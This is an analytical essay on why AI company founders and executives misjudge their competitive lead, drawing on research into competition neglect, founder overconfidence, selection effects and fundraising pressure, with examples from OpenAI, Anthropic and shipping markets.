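Chance decided how the entrants ranked in half of the rounds, and in the other half rank depended on how well they did at puzzles or a trivia quiz. More people entered when rank depended on skill. Every player took part in both kinds of round, so a taste for gambling couldn't explain the difference.

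Entry was highest in sessions where the invitation had told people that skill would affect their earnings. People who thought they were good at trivia had more reason to volunteer, but they seem to have overlooked that the other volunteers had come for the same reason. AI companies recruit in a similar way. Greg Brockman may have been right in 2018 that OpenAI had the most talented team, but DeepMind was also selecting its staff for talent.

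Players also earned $1 each time they correctly forecast the number of entrants. These forecasts show that many players entered even though they expected so many rivals that the other entrants would lose money on average. They thought that they themselves would make a profit.

The result may not be very robust. Danková and Servátka (2019) point out in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* that six of the eight original sessions included only men. They repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that betting on skill led to more entry and lower profits. Telling people beforehand that skill would matter reduced entry, because the women who volunteered entered less often. Their caution was reasonable, since they did worse than the men on the quiz about sports and current events. In a second experiment, Danková and Servátka replaced the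 quiz with addition problems and found no sign that overconfidence increased entry.

The chief executives of the leading AI companies are all men, but that is a weak reason to prefer the original result. People may also enter for reasons other than overconfidence. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, and report an experiment that supports this. A founder could enjoy betting on AI without thinking the odds are good.

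### Do entrants ignore their rivals or underrate them?

Entrants may forget about their rivals, in which case they need a reminder, or consider them and wrongly expect to beat them, in which case they need better evidence. Researchers disagree about which mistake is more common.

Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied three groups: entrepreneurs, working professionals who had considered starting a company but hadn't, and participants in an experiment. All three explained their decisions mainly by how good they thought they were at the work, and gave much less thought to how strong their rivals were. This self-focus can also keep people out of a business, because someone who finds it difficult may not consider that everyone else does too.

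Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, tested whether people choose competitions better when prompted to think about their competitors. They gave 160 people an easy quiz and a hard one, then let them compete for a prize on either quiz or take a small gamble instead. Outscoring competitors improved a person's chance of winning. Half of the participants first had to estimate the others' scores and choices, yet 65% of this group chose the easy quiz, compared with 64% of the rest. Most of those who chose the easy quiz would have had higher expected winnings on the hard one, where there was less competition.

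Cain and colleagues conclude that people misjudge contests more because they think they are better than the competition than because they neglect it. Their first experiment gives some evidence that neglect also matters. When participants explained their choices, 72% of those who mentioned how many others would compete had chosen the contest with the higher expected winnings, compared with 44% of the rest. Thinking about rivals without being told to may improve people's choices, or careful people may be more likely both to think about rivals and to choose well.

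The people who chose the hard quiz are a closer comparison with AI founders. Moore and Healy found that most people think they are worse than average at hard tasks. But people who choose to compete at one usually don't think this. In the second experiment, people who entered the hard contest thought they had scored 0.24 points above the average participant. They had scored about 0.44 points above it, so they slightly underrated themselves.

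But people who were better than the average participant weren't necessarily better than the other entrants, who were also good at the hard quiz. An AI founder can be right about being exceptional and still overestimate the chance of coming first, because the rivals are exceptional too. The people who chose the hard quiz benefited because few others had entered, but a founder whose rivals have raised tens of billions of dollars can't count on having so few competitors.

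### Shipowners

The shipping industry may be an example of competition neglect with much larger sums at stake. In 2001 a five-year-old Panamax, a mid-sized cargo ship, cost $14 million and earned $5,325 a day. By December 2007 a Panamax of the same age cost $89 million and earned $61,000 a day. Shipping companies ordered so many new ships that by August 2008 the orders exceeded 75% of the existing fleet. New ships take 18 to 36 months to build, so the effect on earnings came later. By 2011 prices and daily earnings had fallen almost to their 2001 levels. An investor who bought a ship in December 2007 lost 76% over the next year, even after counting what the ship earned.

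Greenwood and Hanson (2013), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, fitted an economic model to data from 1976 to 2011 and estimated that shipowners anticipated only about half of their competitors' investment response to a rise in demand. The owners also overestimated how long high demand would last. They behaved as if 80% of a jump in demand would remain after a year, when the true figure was 68%. This error compounds, so after three years an owner would expect 51% of the jump to remain, when only 31% would.

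Greenwood and Hanson inferred these beliefs from prices and investment, so the estimates depend on their model. Investors might instead have knowingly accepted lower returns during booms, though Greenwood and Hanson think the swings were too large for that. A master's thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, found that investors in container ships also expected high earnings to last too long, but found no statistically significant evidence of competition neglect. Overestimating demand is therefore the better supported of the two errors.

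Dry bulk shipping has hundreds of competing companies, and none owns more than a few percent of the fleet, so an owner can easily lose track of what ships the others are ordering. OpenAI, by contrast, is well aware that it competes with Google. If AI companies neglect their competition, it is more likely because they assume that rivals will carry on as before. Zuckerberg may have assumed this in July 2024, when he did not foresee OpenAI's reasoning models.

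### How unreleased models create a false lead

Suppose two companies are equal. Each finishes a model on 1 January, tests it for four months and releases it on 1 May. By then, each has finished a better model, which it keeps to itself.

Two AI companies can each believe they are ahead of the other if each compares its own unreleased model with its rival's released one. Suppose that on 1 May, each finds that the other's new release is as good as its own model from January. Each then concludes that it is four months ahead.

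The general rule is:

perceived lead = true lead + rival's release delay

The true lead is the gap between the two companies' best internal models, which is zero in this example. Each company therefore perceives a lead of 0 + 4 = 4 months. It can correct the mistake by subtracting the rival's delay, which gives 4 − 4 = 0.

Two companies can therefore each claim a four-month lead without exaggerating. Their true leads add up to zero, because one company's lead is the other's lag, but their perceived leads add up to their combined release delays, which total eight months here.

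An outsider who compares only released models sees:

public lead = true lead + rival's release delay − company's own release delay

If the delays are equal, they cancel out. The outsider correctly sees a tie, despite knowing less than either company.

The correction is harder to apply in practice, because a company usually doesn't know its rival's delay. It might assume the delay is the same as its own. If its own delay is four months and an equal rival's is six, the rival looks six months behind, and subtracting four still leaves a false lead of two months. The gap between a rival's public and internal models also grows between releases. If the rival keeps improving its internal models but releases nothing for two months after 1 May, its best public model will be six months behind its best internal one.

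In late November 2026, for example, OpenAI's best public model was tied with Anthropic's on the ECI, but OpenAI also had a better model that it hadn't released. Parekh estimates from OpenAI's own chart that the unreleased model scores about 0.73 on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, compared with 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An OpenAI employee who saw a tie in public and a stronger model at work could sincerely conclude that OpenAI was ahead. But Anthropic had unreleased models too, and the companies measure perplexity on different data, so OpenAI couldn't work out its lead from that score.

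A company that holds back its own models for months has good reason to suspect that its rivals do the same. Not knowing how long a rival's delay lasts isn't a bias, but forgetting that the delay exists is harder to excuse. Some of the error that looks like missing information may therefore be competition neglect.

If a company misjudged its lead only because it lacked information about a rival's model, it should lower its estimate once the rival releases that model. Anthropic's claim about Mythos could easily have been this kind of mistake, because it came before GPT-5.5. Zuckerberg's forecast of January 2025 is harder to explain this way, because OpenAI had already released o1.

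Secrecy can also make a company underrate itself. Its staff see its failed training runs and its arguments about what to do next, while its rivals mostly announce successes. This may be why Sernau ranked Google too low in 2023.

### When inside knowledge helps

Insiders also know much that outsiders don't, including how good the company's next model is, whether its training is going well and how much computing power the company has bought. Some know about rivals too, because researchers change employers. If a new recruit reveals that a rival's internal model is three months ahead of its public one, the company can subtract three months from its estimate of its own lead without waiting for the release.

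Recruits can give a company only limited information about their former employer. They may owe it confidentiality, and what they know soon goes out of date. Having just left, they may also have a lower opinion of it than those who stayed.

A company's knowledge of itself improves a forecast of its lead only up to a point. Suppose its forecasts of its own ECI score are typically off by 2 points and its forecasts of a rival's score by 6. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the predicted gap is:

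√(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3 points

An outsider whose forecasts of each company's score are typically off by 6 points has a typical error of √(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 points in forecasting the gap. The insider's error is about a quarter smaller. But even if the company knew its own future score exactly, its forecast of the gap would typically be off by 6 points, because its uncertainty about the rival would remain.

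Suppose the company also forgets the rival's release delay. The top score rises by 14 points a year, so a four-month delay makes the rival look 4.7 points worse than it is. This raises the insider's typical error to 7.9 points and removes most of the insider's advantage over the outsider. A six-month delay raises the typical error to 9.4 points, and the outsider then does better if the two companies' delays are about equal.

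Inside knowledge should help most when the result depends mainly on the company itself and is not far off. A company that has finished training a model and is running final tests should know better than anyone when it will be released. A company should also have an advantage in forecasting its next year's revenue, because it can see its orders and how fast they are growing. OpenAI's 2024 forecast of its 2025 revenue was much closer than the one AI Digest's outside forecasters made for three companies combined. The questions and starting figures were different, but the result is what one would expect if inside knowledge helped.

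A forecast that is consistently too optimistic can still be useful. The thesis students finished three weeks late on average, but those who predicted later dates tended to finish later. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. If a company says that one model will take twice as long as another, it may be right about which will come first even if both are late.

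Outsiders can also be wrong. A forum post, *Planning Fallacy*, argues that experienced outsiders who remember similar projects are often much more accurate than the people carrying them out. But the observers in the study by Buehler and colleagues relied more on past experience than the people doing the tasks, and they still predicted dates that were too late. An outsider who automatically adds six months to every company's forecast could also predict dates that are too late.

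## Are founders more optimistic than other people?

Most studies find that founders are more optimistic than employees and hired managers, especially about their own businesses. Selection is part of the reason, since people who think their idea will fail rarely start a company. Founders can therefore be too optimistic as a group even if the population they come from is not.

### What new business owners expect

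Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. They asked owners for the odds that their own business would succeed and the odds for "any business like yours". On average, owners gave their own business 8.1 chances in 10 and similar businesses 5.9. A third said their own success was certain. Only 5% thought their chances were worse than those of similar businesses, and 68% thought they were better.

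Earlier studies had found that at least half of businesses closed or changed hands within five years. If the right answer was 5 chances in 10, the owners were too optimistic about themselves by:

(8.1 − 5.9) + (5.9 − 5.0) = 2.2 + 0.9 = 3.1 points

They overrated businesses like theirs by 0.9 points, and the other 2.2 points were overplacement.

The right answer may have been higher than 5. An owner who sells a thriving shop counts as a failure in statistics on changes of ownership, and about half of these businesses had already survived a year. But survival doesn't seem to have made the owners confident, since those who had just started were as optimistic as those who had been in business for 16 months or more.

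The owners' confidence also had little to do with how well prepared they were. Cooper and colleagues looked at nine factors that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, experience and starting capital. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves.

Cooper and colleagues suspect that people talk up a choice once they have made it, as gamblers do after betting on a horse. If so, starting a company makes people more optimistic, and founders may not have been unusually optimistic beforehand. Testing this requires knowing what they expected before they started their companies.

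LSE's *Self employment attracts the optimist* (2017) describes a British survey that followed people for 16 years, asking how they expected their finances to change and how much they earned. Employees who later became self-employed were already more over-optimistic than those who never did. Their bias grew when they started working for themselves and shrank when they stopped, but it stayed above that of people who had always been employees. So optimists are more likely to become self-employed, and self-employment seems to make them more optimistic. Some of the increase may be due to timing, because people probably leave a job when they feel most hopeful about self-employment.

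Cassar (2010), in *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*, found that people who were still setting up a business substantially overestimated their chances of getting it going. This may not apply to founders of AI companies, who aren't much like self-employed plumbers, for example.

### Founders and hired managers

Founders differ from ordinary employees in many ways besides optimism, so managers are a better comparison. Busenitz and Barney (1997) compared founders with managers in large organisations and concluded that founders were more prone to overconfidence and to the *representativeness heuristic* (judging by how typical something looks, often by generalising from a few cases). Canavati and colleagues (2016) repeated the study with a wider and more recent survey in *Looking Upstream and Downstream in Entrepreneurial Cognition*. The entry *Differences between entrepreneurs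 and managers in large organizations* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this as the only replication and counts it as successful.

*Entrepreneurship, Management, and Cognitive Reflection* (Fossen and Neyse, 2024) tested how well 1,961 adults resist answers that seem obvious but are wrong. A well-known question of this kind asks the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say ten cents, but the answer is five. Entrepreneurs resisted such answers less than hired managers did, and overconfidence partly explained the difference. Fossen and Neyse registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

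*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) is the study most relevant to the leaders of large technology companies. It covers companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American listed companies. On Twitter and in calls with investors, founders who still ran their companies used more optimistic language than hired chief executives. The founders were also more likely to forecast earnings that turned out too high.

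Lee and colleagues also looked at what chief executives did with their stock options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price. Someone who keeps valuable options instead of using them usually expects the share price to rise further, and loses money if it falls. Founders' decisions about their options suggested that they were more likely than other chief executives to think the market undervalued their company. So their optimistic statements seem to have been at least partly sincere, not just salesmanship. Investors didn't seem to allow for founders' optimistic bias.

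These studies measure different kinds of overconfidence, which needn't occur together. *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship* (Kraft, Guenther and colleagues, 2022) combined 62 studies and separated overestimation, overplacement and overprecision. The three had different effects at different stages of starting and running a business.

### How selection makes founders too optimistic

*Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) identifies selection as probably the strongest source of founders' optimism. People make random errors when they judge an idea, and those who overestimate it are more likely to act on it. Founders can therefore be more optimistic than other people without having an unusual psychology.

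Suppose that an idea has a 20% chance of success and many equally informed people estimate that chance. Their estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points. Only those whose estimate is above 30% start a company. That cut-off is one standard deviation above the average, so about 16% of them start one. Their average estimate is:

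average + standard deviation × (height of the curve at the cut-off / share of people above it)

= 20 + 10 × (0.242 / 0.159) ≈ 35%

If 10,000 people consider the idea, 1,587 start companies. These founders expect about 559 successes, but only about 317 succeed. Although the 10,000 people are right on average, the founders overestimate their chance of success by an average of 15 percentage points.

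Suppose that investors fund only the most confident tenth of these founders. The 159 funded founders put their chances of success at 45% on average, but they still succeed only 20% of the time. In this example, investors who look for conviction end up funding the founders who most overestimate their chances.

Some confident founders do have better ideas or more skill. Suppose half of the variance in people's estimates comes from real differences in their chances and half from error. Founders then have a better than average chance of success, at 28%, but they expect 35%. The most confident tenth have a 33% chance and expect 45%. Investors who back them are choosing better companies, but they should not believe the founders' figures.

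The size of the bias also depends on what people give up to start a company and how much they know. A person with a good job needs a higher estimate of the company's prospects to leave it. A new idea is harder to judge than a familiar one, so people's estimates vary more.

| Case | Founders' average estimate | Their true chance |
|---|---|---|
| People start if their estimate is above 30% | 35% | 20% |
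| Better jobs: people start only above 40% | 44% | 20% |
| A newer idea: standard deviation of 15 points | 39% | 20% |
| Investors fund the most confident tenth | 45% | 20% |
| Half the variance is real | 35% | 28% |
| Half the variance is real, most confident tenth | 45% | 33% |

Founders could correct for this by asking how many people had considered something similar and decided against it, but the model assumes that they don't. The same mistake causes the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the value of an item tends to win it and pay too much.

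### Optimistic founders and their loans

Landier and Thesmar tested these ideas on French businesses that founders had started or taken over in 1994 or 1998. They compared the expectations founders had reported to the national statistical office with the firms' later tax records. As the selection model predicts, founders with more education were more optimistic, presumably because they could have found better jobs. Founders with a new idea of their own were also more optimistic, while those who knew the industry or had taken over an existing firm were less optimistic.

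But many French founders expected too little. Under every definition of growth that Landier and Thesmar tried, more than 12% of founders had expected growth that didn't come, and at least 24% had grown without expecting to. These figures may make founders look more cautious than they were, because the tax records left out firms with annual sales below €110,000, which probably included many that grew less than their founders expected. Some founders were too optimistic both when they started and three years later.

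These founders also borrowed differently. Suppose a founder borrows €100,000 for a project that has a 50% chance of being good. If it is bad, the firm can still earn €120,000 by switching to a safer plan. With a long-term loan, the founder repays €100,000 in either case. With a short-term loan, a founder with a bad project can't repay in time, and the lender takes over the firm and collects the €120,000. The lender can therefore ask for only €80,000 if the project is good and still break even:

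0.5 × €80,000 + 0.5 × €120,000 = €100,000

A realistic founder expects to give up €100,000 on average with either loan and chooses the long-term one because it is less risky. A founder who is certain that the project is good sees the short-term loan as a bargain because he expects to repay €80,000 instead of €100,000.

Landier and Thesmar (2009) found that founders in the French data who had been too optimistic used more short-term debt. A firm already in trouble might also run up an overdraft and then miss its forecast, which would create the same pattern. To reduce this problem, they measured optimism by the founder's forecasting errors three years later, and the link remained. Founders who accept a loan knowing they could lose the firm probably believe what they say about its prospects.

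Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* reports that optimistic founders preferred inside financing to outside financing. AI founders who need billions of dollars for chips seldom have that choice.

### Can it be rational to start a company that will probably fail?

A small chance of a very large gain can justify starting a company, even for someone who is not optimistic about its chances. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and could instead spend four years on a start-up without pay. If the start-up has a 5% chance of making her $200 million, she gives up $4 million in salary for an expected $10 million. She can also return to a job after a year if the start-up is going badly, which would reduce the salary she loses. Some people would still refuse because they dislike risk, but starting the company would not be a mistake.

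Founders might also start businesses because they enjoy being their own boss. Chwolka and Raith cite a research survey that lists such benefits as a possible explanation, along with overconfidence and attitudes to risk. Landier and Thesmar doubt that enjoyment is enough to explain the choice. They cite one study in which the median founder earned 35% less after ten years than a job would have paid. They use another to calculate that the pleasure of running a firm would have to be worth about 150% of the founder's annual income to make up for the poor return and the risk.

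The researcher has good reasons to start her company, but if asked about its chances of success, she should still say 5%. A large potential payoff can explain why people start companies, but not why they say they will probably succeed. The owners Cooper and colleagues surveyed put their chances at 81% on average, and few of their businesses could have made anyone hundreds of millions of dollars.

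Founders may also sound more confident in surveys than they are, because they may not want to tell a stranger that a business they have worked hard on will probably fail. This could explain some of the 81%, but it explains the loans and stock options less well, because those founders had their own money at stake.

Skill can justify one founder's confidence but not the whole group's. More than half of founders can be better than average if a few are far below it. But if each owner's business is one of the "businesses like yours", the owners' average chance of success can't be 8.1 in 10 when the average for all such businesses is 5.9.

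Looking only at successful founders also makes founders' optimism seem more justified than it was. In the selection example, 317 founders succeeded after giving themselves an average chance of 35%. An interviewer who met only these founders might think they had underestimated their chances. Interviewing founders who failed wouldn't fully solve this. *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (2009) reports that people who gave up on a start-up later remembered giving it a lower chance of success than they had stated at the time. Founders who misremember their old forecasts will find it hard to learn from them.

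Overconfidence may still be good for a company. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (2022), a meta-analysis of 199 studies of chief executives, concludes that overconfidence doesn't automatically hurt performance and can create value by pushing executives to take risks. An investor could sensibly back an overconfident founder and still disbelieve the founder's forecast.

### What applies to AI founders

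None of these studies tested AI founders as a group. Under the selection model, they might be more optimistic than most. The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic could have had excellent jobs elsewhere, and nobody had past cases for judging what their company would achieve. Investors then decided which AI companies could afford to train large models, perhaps partly based on how confident the founders were.

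Many AI leaders have a lot of expertise, which should reduce the bias. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had worked on AI for years before most investors took an interest. But researchers learn mainly about the technology from their experiments, and get much less practice at predicting what rivals will do. Long experience may therefore improve founders' forecasts of when AI will advance more than their forecasts of where their company will rank.

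The small-business studies are a poor guide to how large the error is among AI founders. Nearly half of the owners in the 1985 survey were in retail, and the median business started with a little over $20,000. In the research that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, technology firms survived much more often than other new businesses. A confident AI founder may therefore be more accurate than those owners about whether their company will survive, though not necessarily about whether it will come first.

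Public claims about leads loosely fit the idea that founders overrate their own companies. Zuckerberg and Musk overrated companies they had founded, while Luke Sernau, an employee, underrated his employer. Revenue forecasts fit the idea less well. OpenAI and Anthropic, both still run by founders, underestimated their revenue, much like the French founders who failed to predict their firms' growth.

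## Does the need to raise money make forecasts more optimistic?

The need to raise money probably makes forecasts somewhat more optimistic, though the evidence comes from experiments and ordinary start-ups, not from AI companies. People who can profit from persuading others come to rate themselves more highly, even in private. Start-ups tend to promise their investors more than they deliver. But they were no more optimistic in years when they raised a new round, according to the study that tested the effect of fundraising most directly.

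### How much money do AI companies need?

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 the company had first proposed, valuing it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). However, Pejic notes that the expected valuation had been $2 trillion.

Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering raised about $93.5 billion and that a private sale of shares to seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, raised another $26 billion. Pejic's total of $107 billion leaves out extra shares that the banks running the offering had an option to buy. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the shares, so Anthropic received about $117.6 billion before fees. It had already raised $65 billion in May.

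This money won't pay Anthropic's bills for long. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the company's spending commitments, mostly for computing, at about $900 billion, with $70 billion due within a year. At that rate, the $117.6 billion would last about 20 months and cover only 13% of the total. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or new investors, so Anthropic needs people to keep believing that it will grow.

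OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026) reports that by October it wanted up to $30 billion more to last until its own flotation. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion. At that rate, $30 billion would cover about eight months of losses. Pejic argues that a poor valuation at the flotation would leave OpenAI short of cash and undermine its story about AI. OpenAI probably has more reason than Anthropic to sound confident at the moment.

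### Can a forecast make itself true?

Money buys chips and staff, so a company that persuades investors it will lead may end up leading because they believed it. Suppose two equally good companies are raising money. One predicts more confidently that it will win, so investors give it $30 billion and its rival $10 billion. It can now buy three times as many chips as its rival. If it has the better model a year later, its forecast has come true, even though neither company had an advantage at the start.

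Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) applied similar reasoning to the flotations, arguing that whichever company sold shares to the public first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centers and talent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* was more sceptical. It said Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting" and that going first wouldn't matter much because most institutional investors would buy shares in all the big AI companies.

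Axios' view fits the record better so far. Meta had plenty of money in 2025 but still fell behind. Money seems necessary for a lead but not sufficient, and a confident forecast can help a company gain one only if it changes who gets the money.

Commercial success can also come before a funding round. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, recalls that in December 2025 Dario Amodei said it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. It did so in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May, and it announced its $65 billion round at the end of that month. Investors in that round were rewarding growth that had already happened, though earlier investors had presumably helped pay for the computing power behind it.

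Amodei's forecast is also a counterexample. He was a founder who needed to raise money, and he correctly predicted that his company would overtake its main rival.

### Exaggeration, self-persuasion and selection

Suppose a founder's evidence supports a 40% chance that her company will have the best model next year, but she tells investors 70%. The need for money could have produced that figure in three ways:

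- **Exaggeration:** she still believes 40%, but says 70% because she thinks investors want to hear it.
- **Self-persuasion:** she has talked herself into 70% while working out how to convince investors.
- **Selection:** she believed 70% all along, and investors chose her over more realistic founders.

Investors hear the same forecast whether a founder believes it or is exaggerating. The need to raise money can make her sincerely optimistic, so funding pressure and sincere optimism can both explain the same forecast.

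Unlike the other two, selection doesn't change what any founder thinks or says. If investors disappeared, this founder would still say 70%, but she wouldn't have the money to build a frontier model, and few people would hear her forecast.

### How people come to believe their own pitch

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested whether people become more confident when they can gain from convincing others. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them in groups of four. They told half of the participants that they could later earn €15 by persuading "employers" in short face-to-face meetings that they had done well on the test. The other half didn't know about the meetings.

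Before any meetings, everyone privately stated the chance that they were in the top two of their group. The payment rules rewarded honest answers, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate. Two of every four people are in the top two, so the answers should have averaged 50%. They averaged 57.8% among people who didn't know about the meetings and 62.0% among people preparing to persuade someone.

The prospect of persuading someone added 4.2 percentage points, about a third of that group's 12-point overconfidence. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis included one unusually modest participant, who had put the chance at 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

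Greater confidence also made participants more persuasive. Before the meetings, each participant trying to persuade the employers drew a ball from a virtual urn. Three-quarters of the balls were black for people in the top two, and three-quarters were red for everyone else, so the colour was a useful but imperfect clue to a person's rank. Luck therefore made some people more or less confident. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate of a participant's chances by about 0.3 points. About half of this effect came from the number the participant stated, and the rest seems to have come from how they behaved.

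Investors may be able to protect themselves against being swayed by a founder's confidence. In an experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, some employers had a short lesson in spotting lies before they met participants. The researchers expected participants' confidence to matter more to these employers, but it didn't help participants persuade them at all.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When these people could learn how well they had done, they looked for information in a way that made good news more likely. An AI company can do the same by testing its model mainly on benchmarks where it expects a high score, which may mislead its staff as much as its customers.

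The question in the first experiment was about rank, so the error was overplacement, which also affects forecasts of a lead. But an increase of 4 to 6 points is modest. Founders pitch for months with billions of dollars at stake, which could make the effect larger. They also see rivals' models and test results, which should reduce their confidence. The experiments don't show which influence is stronger.

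Self-persuasion makes internal documents harder to interpret. If an executive's private emails are as optimistic as the pitch to investors, that is good evidence that the executive wasn't lying, but making the pitch may still have caused the optimism.

### Start-ups' forecasts for their investors

*Venture capital* firms invest in young companies in exchange for shares, and they usually want to see financial forecasts. Armstrong, Davila and colleagues (2007), in *Biases in multi-year management financial forecasts*, compared such forecasts from private American companies with the results. IESE Insight's *Profiting from prediction bias* gives the average errors:

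| Forecast | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Profit, all companies | 35% too high | 122% too high |
| Revenue, biotechnology | 49% too high | 305% too high |
| Revenue, retail | 41% too low | 3% too high |

An error of 305% could come from moderate optimism about annual growth that compounds, rather than from deliberate exaggeration. If a company expects its revenue to double every year but it grows by 51% a year, its five-year forecast will be about four times the true figure, an error of roughly 305%.

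On average, the companies slightly underestimated their revenue one year ahead and hugely overestimated it five years ahead. Compounding can't explain that change in direction. They also underestimated their first-year expenses. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the forecasts were partly strategic. Forecasting modest revenue and low costs for the next year makes a company look careful. Forecasting huge profits in five years makes it look worth funding, and no one can check that forecast until the company has spent the money.

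The errors were also larger where a company's assets were hard to verify. An investor can compare a new shop with existing shops, but can't easily check what an unproven drug or an unreleased AI model is worth. Founders may have exaggerated more in these cases because they were less likely to be caught. But they may also have made larger honest mistakes, since biotechnology founders themselves find it harder to know what their drug is worth. The study didn't measure what founders privately believed, so it can't isolate the effect of needing money.

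Sievers and Mokwa (2012), in *Biases in Management Forecasts of Venture-Backed Start-Ups*, found that German start-ups greatly overestimated revenue even one year ahead. Modest first-year forecasts may therefore be specific to the American companies in the earlier sample. Teams with management experience overestimated more, perhaps because they had learned what investors want to see or because past success had made them more confident.

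OpenAI's forecasts look more like those of the American start-ups. It underestimated its revenue and spending in the short term, and its most extravagant promises are for 2030. This doesn't prove that OpenAI planned the pattern, because demand for AI surprised almost everyone.

### Are forecasts more optimistic in a funding year?

Collewaert, Vanacker and colleagues (2021), in *The sandwich game*, come closest to testing the effect of fundraising. They obtained 320 revenue forecasts that 82 companies had sent privately to a European venture capital firm, each for the year ahead. They measured the error as:

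forecast bias = (forecast − result) / (forecast + result)

Companies overestimated their revenue 68% of the time. Their average bias, measured as the forecast minus actual revenue, divided by the sum of the two, was about 0.10. A company that forecasts €1.22 million and earns €1 million has this bias, so a typical forecast was about 22% too high.

Companies raised a new round in 30% of the years studied. After adjusting for differences such as company age and size, Collewaert and colleagues found no more bias in those years than in others. They found the same in 148 forecasts sent to a second venture capital firm in another country.

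This is evidence against a simple link between fundraising and exaggeration, but it doesn't rule one out. All these companies depended on investors every year, whether or not they raised a round, so the study has no comparison group that didn't need outside money. In the year the firm first invested, the average bias was 0.16, meaning forecasts were 38% too high, and the bias shrank in later years. Companies may have exaggerated most when trying to win over a new investor, or they may have become better at forecasting.

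Some entrepreneurs admitted shaping their forecasts for investors. One told the researchers that investors who see a low forecast think "you're not ambitious enough", so "you are almost forced to lie". He called his own forecast of 8 million for 2023 an "engineered number" and said he would have had no money if he had forecast 3 million.

But the venture capital firm rated companies as riskier after they missed an inflated forecast, and Collewaert and colleagues found no evidence that inflated forecasts helped companies raise another round. One entrepreneur said it was like being in a sandwich, between investors who expect high numbers and the trouble that comes from missing them.

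Founders exaggerated less than hired chief executives. Their forecasts were about 15% too high, compared with 27% for the hired executives. This is surprising, since Lee and colleagues found that founders of large listed companies were more likely than hired executives to forecast earnings too high. Collewaert and colleagues think founders worry more than hired executives about losing an investor's trust, because they expect to stay with the company longer.

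Two experiments with people who had run businesses tested this explanation. In one, participants who imagined being founders cared more about seeming credible to investors than those who imagined being hired executives. In the other, the researchers told participants that their best estimate of next year's revenue was $800,000 and asked them to choose a figure to give investors, so any higher figure was an exaggeration. Participants exaggerated less when the researchers had prompted them to think about their credibility.

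Companies have less reason to be careful with claims about who has the best model than with revenue forecasts. An investor can compare a revenue forecast with the accounts at the end of the year, but receives no similar statement of the company's lead.

### Do investors choose the most optimistic founders?

If investors fund only companies with high enough forecasts, the funded companies' forecasts will be high even if most founders are honest. Suppose investors require a forecast of at least $100 million in revenue. A founder who expects $60 million has to inflate her forecast or give up on raising the money, while a founder who expects $110 million can tell the truth. If the first founder inflates her forecast, both companies appear in the investors' records with forecasts of at least $100 million, and nobody can tell from the figures which founder was honest.

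Investors can discount forecasts to correct for exaggeration, but this can force honest founders to exaggerate too. Suppose investors assume that every forecast is 25% too high and divide it by 1.25. If a founder honestly forecasts $80 million, they will think she expects $64 million. To make them believe $80 million, she has to say $100 million. The investors aren't deceived in this case, but a journalist who obtains the pitch deck may take the $100 million literally.

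There is some evidence that venture investors choose badly. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used French administrative data to predict which new companies would do well. They found that investors backed some companies that were predictably poor and rejected others that were predictably good. Investors gave too much weight to traits common among past successful founders, such as being male, having gone to an elite school or being based in Paris. Founders with these traits did succeed more often, but by less than investors seemed to think.

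Lyonnet and Stern's results suggest that a founder's image can influence who gets money. But the results don't show that investors prefer optimistic forecasts. The venture capital firm that Collewaert and colleagues studied became warier of companies that missed their forecasts. Selection is therefore the least well supported of the three routes. It could still matter more in AI than elsewhere, because so few companies can raise enough money to compete.

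### AGI as a story for investors

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that companies use the promise of AGI to keep raising money. Their repeated claim that AGI is close has become central to their pitch to investors. It also helps justify spending on ever more computing power, which favors the few companies that already have it.

AGI makes a good story for investors because it isn't tied to any product. An investor disappointed by this year's model can still believe in the next one. AI Now also points out that companies make AGI sound inevitable by saying that if one company doesn't build it, another will. An investor who accepts this will worry less about whether AI is a good investment than about missing the winner. Anthropic put the same pressure on investors in its 2023 pitch deck.

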